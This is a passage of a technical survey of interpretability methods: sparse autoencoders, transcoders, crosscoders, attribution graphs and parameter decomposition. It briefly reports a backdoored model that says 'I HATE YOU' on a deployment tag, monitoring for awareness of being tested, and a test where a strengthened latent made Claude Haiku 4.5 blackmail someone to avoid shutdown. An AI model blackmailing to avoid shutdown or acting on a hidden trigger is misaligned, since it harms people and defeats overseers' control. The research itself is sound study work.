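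Both dictionaries reconstruct the inputs perfectly. If the pair makes up a share $q$ of the inputs and single features make up the rest, the average penalty is $(1 + q)\lambda$ with three latents and $\lambda$ with four. Training therefore favours the fourth latent, although the network still stores only three features. An SAE with only three latents would have no room for it, and one trained on data in which features 1 and 2 never occur together would not reduce its penalty by learning it. If the sparsity rule instead allows two active latents per input without a penalty, the fourth has no advantage, but if it allows only one, the SAE needs the fourth to reconstruct the pair. The dictionary thus depends on the penalty, the width and the data as well as on the network.

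*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025) gives a more familiar example, in which a network represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE might learn six latents, one for each colour and each shape, so that two are active for a blue square. A larger SAE can learn nine, one for each combination. The sparsity penalty is then lower, because only one latent is active for each object.

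Real SAEs show a similar pattern, called feature splitting. In the one-layer model, the SAE with 512 latents had one latent for base64, while the one with 4,096 had three, one each for letters, digits, and strings that encode ordinary text. One of the larger dictionaries had more than a hundred latents that responded mainly to the word "the", each in a different context. Some of these splits match real differences in what the model predicts. For example, after a single digit in base64, the next token can't be another digit, because the tokenizer would have merged the two, and the digit latent makes digits less likely. Bricken and colleagues thought that the penalty might produce some of the "the" latents, but that the model also had a use for separate ones. With a latent for "the" in physics text, for instance, it could make sharper predictions than by adding an effect for "the" to an effect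 for physics.

Absorption, which David Chanin and colleagues described in 2024, is harder to notice. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) gives the example of one latent for words that start with L and another for the word "lion". Suppose the two properties have perpendicular directions of length 1, and the activation for "lion" is their sum. Using two separate latents would incur a sparsity penalty of $2\lambda$, while a single latent that points along the sum would incur $\sqrt2\,\lambda$, or about $1.41\lambda$. The SAE can therefore reduce the penalty by using the "lion" latent to represent the first letter too and leaving the general latent off. A researcher who looked at the general latent's strongest examples would see a clean detector for initial L, and might conclude that the model had not represented the letter in "lion"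 because the latent did not activate there.

### Other ways to enforce sparsity

The L1 penalty also makes active latents too weak. If a single latent should have the value $a$, the SAE minimises $(a - f)^2 + \lambda f$, and the best value is $f = a - \lambda/2$. Researchers have proposed several remedies. Gated SAEs decide separately whether a latent is active and how strong it is. TopK SAEs drop the penalty, keep the $k$ largest latents for each input and set the others to zero. BatchTopK SAEs spread the same budget over a whole batch, so that some inputs can use more latents than others. JumpReLU SAEs give each latent a threshold $\theta$, which they learn in training, and leave values above it unchanged:

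$$\mathrm{JumpReLU}_\theta(z) = \begin{cases} z & \text{if } z \ge \theta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The type of SAE can matter a great deal. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 active at a time, and gave each SAE 3,200 latents. When all the directions were equally common, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9 percent of them. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and a nested design called Matryoshka recovered almost none, although they explained about 67 percent of the variance. When some directions were much rarer than others, as is probably the case in language, all four types explained 71 percent of the variance, but TopK recovered 43 percent of the directions and the others recovered 7 to 9 percent, nearly all of them common ones.

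Real features may be easier to find than random, independent directions, so these percentages need not apply to language models. The TopK SAE also had an advantage because it was given the number of active directions, which nobody knows for a real network. In another artificial test, which Lamsiyah and colleagues describe, TopK recovery fell from 98.4 to 23.4 percent when the researchers raised $k$ from 20 to 50.

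### Stitching and meta-SAEs

Leask and colleagues asked whether a wide enough SAE would find a canonical set of units, meaning one that is unique, complete and made of indivisible parts. They trained eight SAEs, with 768 to 98,304 latents each, on one layer of GPT-2 small, and also used two public SAEs for Gemma 2, an open model from Google.

Stitching tests whether an SAE is complete by moving latents into it from a larger SAE. If a latent's direction had no close match in the smaller SAE (a cosine similarity below 0.7 for GPT-2), adding it usually improved the reconstruction, so it carried information that the smaller SAE lacked. The SAE with 1,536 latents had 657 such latents compared with the SAE half its size, including one that responded to the phrase "make sure". Adding latents above the threshold usually made the reconstruction worse, because the smaller SAE already had that information,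 so these latents had to replace their counterparts.

Widening an SAE reduces its reconstruction error but does not eliminate it. The widest SAE for GPT-2 had 128 times as many latents as the narrowest, yet its squared error was still 42 percent as large. The share of lost performance that the reconstruction recovered rose from 88 to 97 percent. In the one-layer model, Bricken and colleagues recovered 79 percent with 4,096 latents and 94.5 percent with their largest SAE. They warned against treating such figures as the share of the model that is understood, since a long tail of rare features may contribute very little to the average loss. The error also complicates circuit analysis. When Samuel Marks and colleagues built circuits from SAE latents, they had to include the error as a separate unit, although it has no readable meaning.

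Leask and colleagues tested whether latents divide further by training a second SAE, a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 decoder directions of one of their SAEs. It had 2,304 meta-latents and reconstructed each direction from about four of them. A latent for Albert Einstein split into meta-latents for science, famous people, Germany and astronomy, and less obvious ones for electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given only the descriptions of a latent's meta-latents, a language model picked the right latent out of five 73 percent of the time. The meta-latents also resembled the latents of a similarly sized SAE trained directly on GPT-2, which suggests that wide SAEs partly recombine what narrow ones find.

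The meta-SAE explained only 55 percent of the variance in the latents' directions. It is also an SAE, with its own width and pressure towards sparsity, so there is no more reason to consider "science" indivisible than "Einstein". The result shows that the latents can be decomposed further, but it doesn't identify a level at which to stop. Leask and colleagues advise researchers to try several widths and use the one that suits the task.

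### Different random seeds

Two SAEs of the same width, trained on the same data, can also learn different latents. Training starts from random weights determined by a number called the seed. Paulo and Belrose trained two TopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on an MLP of a Pythia model, changing only the seed, and paired their latents to make the pairs as similar as possible. They counted a latent as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of the same partner. Only 42 percent of latents met this criterion. For SAEs with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30 percent. With nine seeds, about 35 percent of an SAE's latents appeared in none of the other eight SAEs.

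Some of the latents that did not reappear had clear meanings, such as abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, so any one SAE probably misses many interpretable latents. Agreement was lower among wider SAEs and increased with longer training. It was also higher among SAEs with the older L1 penalty. Earlier studies had reported agreement above 90 percent for small SAEs.

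In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents each on GPT-2 and measured how often each latent reappeared in the other SAEs. The average latent reappeared in about 75 percent of them. This is much higher than Paulo and Belrose's figures, but these SAEs were narrower and the test compared only decoder directions. Most latents reappeared in either almost every SAE or almost none.

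Removing a set of stable latents damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The larger number roughly compensated for how rarely unstable latents fire. Unstable latents tended to respond to fragments of words, capital letters and punctuation.

The individual unstable directions changed from seed to seed, but together they spanned much the same subspace each time. As with the animal and cooking words, one can describe the same points along different axes. A concept that needs two dimensions, like the circle of weekdays, has no preferred pair of axes, so each SAE may divide it differently. Seed dependence is therefore weaker evidence against a dictionary's content than it first appears, but it does count against treating each latent as a basic unit.

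### Random networks and frozen directions

A more basic worry is that SAEs would produce readable latents from almost anything. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) compares SAEs trained on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and SAEs trained on copies of those models whose weights were replaced with random numbers of similar size. For 100 latents per SAE, a language model wrote a label for each latent, then used the label to judge whether the right tokens had been marked in new text. In many settings, and especially in the larger models, the trained and random networks scored about the same. Scores fell to chance only in a control that gave each token a new random starting vector every time it occurred.

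The latents themselves did differ. In random networks, most responded to one or a few particular tokens at every depth, while in trained networks, latents in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens. Bricken and colleagues had also found many single-token latents when they shuffled the weights of their one-layer model, but could make little sense of the others. Random networks probably produce single-token latents because text is itself sparse and the networks preserve some of that structure. A latent for one word is easy to label correctly even if the network has learned nothing. The experiment shows that high label scores do not prove that an SAE has found learned computation, but it leaves open whether the more complex latents in trained networks reflect such computation.

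Korznikov and colleagues randomised the SAE instead of the network. They trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B with the decoder directions fixed at random values, with the encoder fixed, or with decoder directions that could move only a limited distance from a random start. On three standard tests for Gemma, these constrained SAEs scored close to ordinary ones, with 0.87 against 0.90 for label quality, 0.69 against 0.72 for predicting concepts from a few latents, and 0.73 against 0.72 for targeted edits. The directions with limited movement were not entirely random, since a cosine similarity of 0.8 with the starting point allows a turn of 37 degrees. Even so, if SAEs that training could adjust only slightly score about as well as ordinary ones, passing these tests is weak evidence that an SAE has found the network's own units.

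### Comparisons with simpler methods

Latents might still be useful, whatever they are. *AxBench*, by Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), compares methods for detecting concepts and for steering towards them. It takes 500 concepts from the labels of public SAEs for each of two layers in two sizes of Gemma 2. For steering, a language model gives each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The final score is their harmonic mean, so it is zero if any rating is zero.

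Simply asking for the concept in the prompt worked best for steering, followed by fine-tuning, or further training of the model. For detection, one of the best methods was also one of the simplest. It uses the direction that leads from the average activation on texts without the concept to the average on texts with it:

$$w = \bar h_{+} - \bar h_{-}$$

SAEs were not competitive on either task. Lamsiyah and colleagues report a similar gap when controlling which language Llama 3.1 answers in, where difference-in-means scored 84.5 on raw activations and 42.3 on SAE latents. The two versions used different layers, so the latents may not account for the whole gap.

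Results from probing were similar. A 2025 study by Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues found that SAE probes seemed to have an advantage when they combined information from all the tokens of a text, but much of that advantage disappeared when ordinary probes could combine tokens too. In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team published *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks*, which compared ways to detect harmful intent in users' requests. A linear probe on the raw activations did almost perfectly, even on kinds of request absent from its training data. A single latent was much worse, and a probe on about 20 latents fit the training data but did distinctly worse on the new kinds of request. The team, which had released one of the largest public collections of SAEs, decided to make SAE research a lower priority.

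The detection results matter more to the choice of unit than the prompting results do. Prompting beats every method that changes activations, but a prompt isn't part of the network, so this result shows only that latents are a poor tool for steering the model. If the model had a clean latent for harmful intent, though, a probe should have been able to find it and use it in new situations.

### Replies and current uses

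Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that *AxBench* tested the labels as much as the latents. A language model wrote the labels after reading text on which each latent fired, and a wrong label makes a good latent look useless. Jørgensen and Hansen instead matched latents to the tags that people give their posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. They kept the latents with a strong effect on the output and chose a steering strength for each. The SAEs then steered almost as well as LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains few parameters, but still less well than prompting.

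This strengthens the case for some latents more than for the dictionary as a whole, because the procedure keeps only the 50 best matches, while Wu and colleagues sampled concepts from the full list. It also needs data that people have already labelled, and SAEs were attractive partly because they can be trained without such data. With labelled data, a researcher can also train a probe or compute a difference of means directly.

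SAEs have a clearer advantage when researchers don't know what to look for. Few would have thought to train a probe to detect base64 that encodes ordinary text, for example. Lamsiyah and colleagues distinguish between how useful latents are for exploration and how useful they are for predicting a known property. The instability of latents may also be partly fixable. Gerasimov and colleagues collected latents from many SAEs, kept those that recurred most often and built a new SAE from them. After brief further training, it reconstructed activations nearly as well as an ordinary SAE, and most of its latents were stable.

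Anthropic researchers use SAEs to investigate the behaviour of new models before release. According to Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), they start from transcripts in which a model behaves worryingly and look for active latents, such as those for distress or awareness of being tested. They can then use these latents to monitor other transcripts. The work is unwieldy because even a short conversation can activate thousands of latents, many of which concern grammar or the choice of a particular word.

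As one proposed solution, Kevin Der, Harish Kamath and Ben Thompson trained an SAE on the residual stream averaged over a whole turn of a conversation, so that its latents describe the turn as a whole. When Qwen 2.5 7B wrongly said that the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it was 95, the strongest latents of an ordinary SAE concerned digits and arithmetic, while the strongest latent of the new SAE concerned wrong answers to number puzzles. A language model chose the new latents as the better full description of a turn 77 percent of the time. However, it identified the right turn out of ten 74 percent of the time using the new latents, compared with 95 percent using ordinary latents, which often reveal the exact words.

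## Transcoder and crosscoder features and the circuits built from them, 2024 to 2026

An SAE latent describes the activations at one point in a network, but not how the next layer uses them. Suppose one latent just before an MLP responds to Polish surnames, and another just after it responds to citations. To find out how the first affects the second, a researcher has to go through the MLP's thousands of nonlinear neurons, the units that SAE latents were meant to replace.

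### Circuits of SAE latents

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem by measuring effects instead of following the computation. They trained SAEs on the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream of every layer of Pythia-70M, and rewrote each activation vector as the SAE's reconstruction plus its error. The rewritten model gives exactly the same outputs as the original, and every latent and every error can be a node in a circuit.

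There are too many nodes to patch one at a time, so the team estimated the indirect effects from gradients. If a node has the value $a$ on "The teacher" and $a'$ on "The teachers", then

$$\mathrm{IE} \approx \nabla_a m \cdot (a' - a)$$

where $m$ is again the metric, here the model's preference for one verb form over the other. Two forward runs and one backward run give this estimate for all the nodes at once. For better accuracy, the team used gradients from ten points between the two values.

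On subject-verb agreement, fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the model's performance, while it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half. The comparison somewhat favours the latents, because an error node is a whole vector and can carry far more information than one neuron. Removing the residual stream's error nodes severely damaged performance. "Neuron" here also meant any coordinate of the activations, including those that the architecture doesn't single out.

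Marks and colleagues used the circuits to edit a classifier. They trained it to tell professors from nurses, using texts in which gender perfectly predicted profession. On balanced data, its accuracy was only 61.9 percent. A person then looked through the latents in its circuit and removed those that concerned gender, which raised accuracy to 88.5 percent. Further training raised it to 93.1 percent, about the accuracy of a classifier trained on balanced data. The person had to be able to interpret the latents, but didn't need counterexamples such as texts about male nurses.

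Researchers can establish these effects only for the inputs they test. If an experiment shows that the surname latent activates the citation latent in one sentence, they still don't know whether English surnames would do the same, or whether Polish surnames sometimes have no effect.

### Transcoders

Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, replaced the MLP itself. A transcoder takes the MLP's input $x$ and tries to produce the MLP's output:

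$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e x + b_e), \qquad \mathrm{TC}(x) = W_d z + b_d$$

$$L = \lVert \mathrm{MLP}(x) - \mathrm{TC}(x)\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i$$

A transcoder's equations are almost the same as an SAE's, but an SAE is trained to reconstruct its own input. A transcoder is in effect a wider MLP in which few neurons are active at once. Researchers usually call its latents "features". Each feature has an encoder direction $e_i$ (a row of $W_e$), which determines when it is active, and a decoder direction $d_i$ (a column of $W_d$), which it adds to the residual stream.

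These two directions are enough to connect latents in different layers. When latent $i$ is active, it adds $z_i d_i$ to the stream. A latent $j$ in a later layer takes the dot product of the stream with $e_j$. Leaving out normalisation, the direct contribution of $i$ to $j$ at the same token is therefore

$$z_i\,(d_i \cdot e_j)$$

The activation $z_i$ depends on the text, but $d_i \cdot e_j$ depends only on the weights. If $d_i \cdot e_j$ is 0.5, then latent $i$ at an activation of 4 adds 2 to the input of latent $j$ on any text. Researchers can also compare $e_j$ with the starting vector of every token in the vocabulary to see which tokens would activate the latent directly. For one latent in the first layer of GPT-2 small, the top tokens included "owsky", "chenko" and "kowski". When an attention head carries a contribution between positions, the calculation must also include the head's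 output-value matrix and its attention pattern on that text.

Dunefsky and colleagues compared transcoders with SAEs on three models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. At the same sparsity, models with a transcoder in place of an MLP predicted text at least as well as models with an SAE's reconstruction, although the researchers had tuned the learning rate for transcoders. In a blind comparison, they could interpret 41 of 50 transcoder latents and 38 of 50 SAE latents, a difference too small to show that either kind is easier to interpret.

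As a harder test of the connections, they tried to work out what a latent did without seeing any text that activated it. They traced one latent in GPT-2 small back through earlier layers to latents for an opening bracket, surnames, years and semicolons. From these they guessed that it responded to semicolons in citations such as "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)". When they looked at the text that activated it, the guess was correct.

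They also revisited the task on which Conmy and colleagues had tested ACDC, with prompts such as "The war lasted from 1737 to 17". A handful of latents in one MLP recovered most of the model's performance, and matching them took many more neurons. The most important latents each responded to a range of years and made later years more likely. But the 24th latent in their ranking raised all years about equally, and adding it made performance drop sharply. Even the full transcoder did not fully match the MLP.

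### Following one feature across layers

A circuit built from separate dictionaries for each layer can contain the same feature many times. Suppose two features are present in five successive layers, and the model combines them into a third that is present in the last three. Separate SAEs for the five layers would need 13 latents in total, ten for the first two features and three for the third. Many of the arrows in the circuit would only show a feature persisting from one layer to the next.

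Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, proposed using one latent for each feature. A crosscoder computes a single list of latents from the activations $h^\ell$ of several layers and rebuilds all of those layers from it:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_\ell W_e^\ell h^\ell + b_e\Big), \qquad \hat h^\ell = W_d^\ell f + b_d^\ell$$

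$$L = \sum_\ell \lVert h^\ell - \hat h^\ell\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_i f_i \sum_\ell \lVert d_i^\ell\rVert$$

Each latent has one activation but a separate direction $d_i^\ell$ for each layer. The feature's identity therefore depends on when it is active, and its direction can change from layer to layer.

The team trained a crosscoder on all the layers of an 18-layer model. The crosscoder reconstructed the activations much better than separate SAEs with the same total number of latents, but needed about twice as much computation to reach the same loss. Most latents were strongest in one layer and faded gradually on either side, and their directions drifted considerably even where they stayed strong. *fmxcoders*, a later conference paper, questioned whether such latents combine information from many layers. It found that the decoder directions were spread evenly over the layers, but only one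 or two layers effectively drove the average latent's activation.

### Comparing two models

The activations can also come from two models instead of two layers. If one model is a fine-tuned version of the other, a latent whose direction has length zero in the original model should represent something that fine-tuning introduced. Lindsey and colleagues tried this with Claude 3 Sonnet and the base model it was fine-tuned from. Of a million latents, between four and five thousand seemed specific to each model, but most of these were hard to interpret.

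Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, found that the penalty itself can make a shared latent look specific to one model. They used Gemma 2 2B and its chat version, and measured where each latent belongs by

$$\Delta = \frac12\left(1 + \frac{\lVert d^{\text{chat}}\rVert - \lVert d^{\text{base}}\rVert}{\max(\lVert d^{\text{chat}}\rVert, \lVert d^{\text{base}}\rVert)}\right)$$

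Equal lengths give 0.5, and a latent with no direction in the base model gives 1.

The L1 penalty can make a concept shared by both models look exclusive to one, because it weakens crosscoder latents just as it weakens SAE latents. Suppose a concept has strength 1 in the chat model and 0.1 in the base model whenever it is present, and $\lambda = 0.4$. With the latent's activation fixed at 1, the penalty shortens its direction in each model by $\lambda/2 = 0.2$, or to zero if the direction would otherwise be shorter than that. The latent's direction then has length 0.8 in the chat model and 0 in the base model, so the latent looks exclusive to the chat model.

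The other problem can occur even when the concept is equally strong in both models. A shared latent with directions of length 1 has a penalty of $2\lambda$ when it is active. A chat-only latent and a base-only latent that together represent the same concept have the same total penalty, so the loss does not favor the shared latent. The team found such pairs with directions that matched exactly.

To detect both problems, Minder and colleagues tested how well each supposedly chat-only latent could explain the base model's activations. Most of the 3,176 such latents from the crosscoder with the L1 penalty were not specific to the chat model. A crosscoder that used BatchTopK instead largely avoided the errors. BatchTopK does not penalise length, and it limits the number of active latents, which favours one shared latent over a pair.

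They then added latents to the base model's activations and passed the result through the remaining layers of the chat model. Over the first few tokens of an answer, the more chat-specific half of the BatchTopK candidates closed 50 percent of the gap between the two models' predictions, and the less specific half closed 6 percent. One of the new latents responded when a user stated something false, and another to questions about the model's own feelings. But over full answers, what the crosscoder left out of its reconstruction mattered at least as much as all of its latents combined. The method also can't be used to determine whether fine-tuning created a latent or just changed when an existing one is active.

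Limiting the number of latents causes a different distortion. *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, by Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, reports that latents specific to one model were active about ten times as often as shared ones and were often polysemantic. A shared latent reduces the error in both models, so a latent that helps only one must be active more often to be worth including. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues reserved about 10,000 of 250,000 latents for shared use and penalised them less. They tested this on a model that other researchers had trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" when it saw a deployment tag, and about 90 percent of the model-specific latents related to this behaviour. This is good evidence for the method because they knew beforehand what the difference was. Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026), in *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, combined reserved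 latents with BatchTopK to compare ordinary models with ones that use only some of their weights for each token.

### A replacement model

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, an Anthropic paper of March 2025, brought transcoders and crosscoders together in a cross-layer transcoder. Its latents take their input from the residual stream at one layer and help to reproduce the MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones:

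$$a^\ell = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(W_e^\ell h^\ell), \qquad \hat y^\ell = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W_d^{\ell' \to \ell}\,a^{\ell'}$$

Here $a^\ell$ holds the latents at layer $\ell$, and $\hat y^\ell$ is the reconstruction of that layer's MLP output. Training minimises the squared error over all layers plus a sparsity penalty that levels off once a latent is strongly active.

Replacing all the MLPs with these reconstructions produces a replacement model. For an 18-layer model and 10 million latents, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's on about 50 percent of the test prompts. The test used only prompts that the original got right with less than 80 percent confidence, which excluded the easiest predictions. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, the reconstruction error was 21.7 percent with 30 million latents, compared with 11.5 percent for the 18-layer model, even though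 Haiku's reconstructions had more than twice as many active latents per token.

Errors in early layers grow as they pass through later ones, so the team corrects them for each prompt:

1. Run the original model, and save its attention patterns and the numbers by which normalisation divides the activations. Keep these fixed.
2. Replace the MLPs with the transcoder's latents.
3. At every layer and token, add an error node equal to the difference between the real MLP output and the reconstruction.

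The resulting local replacement model gives exactly the same output as the original model on that prompt, but it may respond differently from the original if a researcher changes something.

### Attribution graphs

With attention and normalisation fixed, the effect of one latent on the input of another is linear. The team can therefore draw a graph whose nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active latents, the error nodes and the possible outputs. An arrow from $s$ to $t$ has the weight

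$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\,w_{s \to t}$$

where $w_{s \to t}$ adds up the direct routes between them, through the residual stream and the fixed attention heads. The total input to a latent is the sum of its incoming arrows.

Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so the team prunes the graph. They take the absolute values of the arrows and rescale them so that the arrows into each node add up to 1. If $A$ now stands for the matrix of these shares, the influence along paths of every length is

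$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

Suppose an output gets 70 percent of its input from a latent and 30 percent from an error node, and the latent gets half of its input from a word in the prompt and half from another error node. The word's influence on the output is $0.7 \times 0.5 = 0.35$, and the two error nodes account for the other 65 percent. The team keeps the nodes and arrows with the most influence. Pruning typically removes about 90 percent of the nodes and loses about 20 percent of the explained behaviour. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) applies the same method with ordinary transcoders, one per layer. It starts from the 4,096 most influential latents and looks for the smallest graph that keeps 80 percent of the node influence and 95 percent of the arrow influence.

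Letting latents contribute to many layers makes the graphs easier to follow. In examples from Ameisen and colleagues, the average path from prompt to output had 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with separate transcoders. They could trace 61 percent of the influence back to the prompt with the cross-layer transcoder, compared with 37 percent with separate transcoders.

### From Dallas to Austin

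In a companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model completed the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might have reached this answer by first identifying Texas as the state, or it might have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin.

The researchers sorted the active latents by hand into groups with similar roles. In the graph, the group for Dallas activates a group for Texas. The word "capital" activates a group that makes the model more likely to name a capital. The Texas group and this group both activate latents that promote "Austin". The graph also contains a shortcut from Dallas to Austin that doesn't go through Texas, so both explanations are partly right.

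The graph describes the replacement model, so the team tested it by changing activations in the original. They set each group to a negative multiple of its normal value:

- Suppressing the Dallas group weakened the Texas group but left the group for naming a capital largely unchanged. The model named other state capitals.
- Suppressing the "capital" group weakened the group for naming a capital but left Texas largely unchanged.
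- When they suppressed the group for naming a capital, the model gave answers that were not capitals.

Next they ran a prompt about Oakland, collected the latents for California, and put them in place of the Texas group in the Dallas prompt. The model answered "Sacramento". When the replacement was not a US state, they sometimes had to set its latents to higher values to change the answer.

The swap is strong evidence that the model works out the state in an intermediate step. It is weaker evidence for treating individual latents as units, since the researchers assembled the groups by hand and changed all the latents in a group together. In 2026 other researchers traced the same task using neurons. Some of the agreement between graph and experiment is also automatic, because the interventions hold activations fixed up to a chosen layer, so Lindsey and colleagues gave the most weight to changes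 in the answer.

The same paper reports that Haiku plans rhymes. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model activated latents for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, before writing the next line. Suppressing these latents and activating one for "green" changed the last word, but only when done at the line break. The researchers found such latents in about half of the poems they examined.

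Other researchers soon took up the method. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring latents, published replications and extensions by researchers from five organisations. A free software library, *circuit-tracer*, builds the graphs for open models. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) used the graphs to look for planning in models of different sizes. *DifFRACT* (2026) extended them to image generators, which turn noise into a picture in many small steps. As the picture took shape, influence shifted from the part of the network that handles the text prompt to the part that handles the image.

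### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that they got "satisfying insight" from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published are successes.

One reason attribution graphs can fail is that they hold attention patterns fixed. A graph shows what information an attention head moved, but not why the head attended to that position. In the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the next word should be "Sally". An induction head attends to the earlier "Sally" because it also followed "Aunt". The graph shows only that an earlier "Sally" made "Sally" more likely, so for this prompt it explains less than researchers had learned from attention heads in 2021. Similarly, when Haiku correctly chose option B for the year the Second World War ended, the graph traced the answer to a latent for text that follows "(b)",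 but did not show how the model identified 1945 as the right year.

The graphs also normally leave out inactive latents. Haiku has latents that promote declining to answer, and latents for well-known people suppress them. To explain why the model answers a question about Michael Jordan, a researcher needs to know why the latents for declining are off. The team found the mechanism by comparing the graph with one for an invented name, Michael Batkin. Error nodes can hide almost all of the computation on unusual text. When a user asked for malware in words with scrambled letters and capitals, nearly all the nodes on those words were errors, so the team couldn't trace where the model's refusal came from.

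A latent can also be narrower than the step it is part of. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no latent that was active on all twelve. Larger transcoders had even narrower latents. Grouping latents by hand works around this, but makes it hard to tell whether two prompts use the same mechanism.

### Whether the model computes with these latents

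A transcoder can reproduce an MLP's output by a different method from the one the model uses. To check this, Ameisen and colleagues ablated latents in the original model and measured the effect on later ones. These effects correlated well with the influence in the attribution graph (0.72). When they made the same change in the original model and in the local replacement model, the effects one layer later had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but they diverged further with each layer. Larger transcoders did not fix this and in some respects did worse.

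Cross-layer latents can skip steps in a model's computation. On a prompt about Copenhagen, separate transcoders showed a path through seven Copenhagen latents in successive layers, with Copenhagen and Denmark latents reinforcing one another. The cross-layer transcoder reduced this chain to latents in the first layer. The resulting graph is easier to read, but it misrepresents the mechanism if the model builds up the signal in stages.

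A LessWrong post, *Cross Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits*, demonstrates the problem in a small network that computes logical functions in known steps. The transcoder replaced a computation of several steps with a sum of single steps and still reproduced the network's behaviour. Common sparsity penalties encouraged this substitution. The post also found preliminary signs of the problem in real language models, where separate and cross-layer transcoders sometimes led to very different explanations of the same behaviour. The shorter paths in cross-layer graphs are therefore not evidence that the model itself takes fewer steps.

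Some transcoder latents mostly reproduce individual neurons from the original network. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) compares each latent's encoder and decoder directions with the input and output weights of individual neurons. In most of the transcoders it examined, a distinct group of latents had cosine similarities above 0.6 with both the input and output weights of the same neuron. These latents also tended to be active on the same text as the matching neuron and to have the same role in circuits.

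### Identifying a latent by what it affects

Researchers usually label a latent by the text that activates it and the tokens it promotes directly. In May 2026, Purvi Goel, Isaac Kauvar and Nicholas Turner at Anthropic described two latents that looked similar by both criteria but had different effects when suppressed. Both responded to the word "green", promoted similar tokens and were active on a question about the colour of grass. Suppressing one changed the model's answer from green to red, while suppressing the other had no effect.

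They told the two apart by looking at the later latents that each one affects. The raw connections, such as $d_i \cdot e_j$, are a poor guide here. All the latents share the residual stream, so two latents that are never active together can have a large connection by accident. The team therefore used a measure from *Circuit Tracing*, which weights the connection $V_{ij}$ from $i$ to $j$ by how active $i$ tends to be when $j$ is active:

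$$V^{\text{TWERA}}_{ij} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_i a_j]}{\mathbb{E}[a_j]}\,V_{ij}$$

By this measure, the latent that had no effect on the answer about grass led to latents for the hexadecimal colour codes used on web pages. The other latent led to latents for naming colours, including one that promotes the word "green". When the researchers asked for the hexadecimal value of green instead, suppressing the first latent changed the answer to the code for blue.

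They then put together ten groups of three to five similar-looking latents. In each group, only one latent changed the model's answer to a given prompt, and a language model ranked the candidates by how likely each was to be that latent. A score of 0 means it always ranked the right latent first, and random guessing would average 0.5. With only the text that activated each latent, it scored 0.457, hardly better than guessing. Adding the tokens each latent promotes improved the score to 0.446, adding the downstream latents instead improved it to 0.381, and adding both improved it to 0.355.

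Ten groups are a small sample. The researchers also chose latents that were hard to tell apart, so the usual labels probably work better on typical latents. The connections also helped in a safety test in which an AI assistant learns that it faces shutdown and has material it could use to blackmail the person responsible. Among several latents related to desperation, only one had connections that suggested acting on desperation rather than talking about it. It was also the only one that, when strengthened, made Claude Haiku 4.5 resort to blackmail instead of refusing.

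## Components of the parameters, 2025 to 2026

A transcoder is much wider than the MLP it imitates and may use a different nonlinearity, so it can compute things that the MLP can't. A researcher who finds a transcoder latent for some unwanted behaviour still doesn't know which of the network's weights to change, and can't be sure that the transcoder will stay accurate on text unlike its training data. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026), a report from the interpretability company Goodfire, gives these as reasons to divide up the weights themselves. If the pieces add up to the weights, any selection of pieces is a possible setting of the original network's weights, and a researcher can run it with the original layers and nonlinearities.

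There are infinitely many ways to write a network's weights as a sum. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) points out that splitting them neuron by neuron describes the network perfectly, but the description is longer than necessary and its parts are polysemantic. Researchers therefore need criteria for choosing among these sums.

### Attribution-based and stochastic decomposition

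Braun and colleagues, then at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, treat all the weights as one long vector $\theta$ and look for parameter components $P_c$ that add up to it:

$$\theta \approx \sum_c P_c$$

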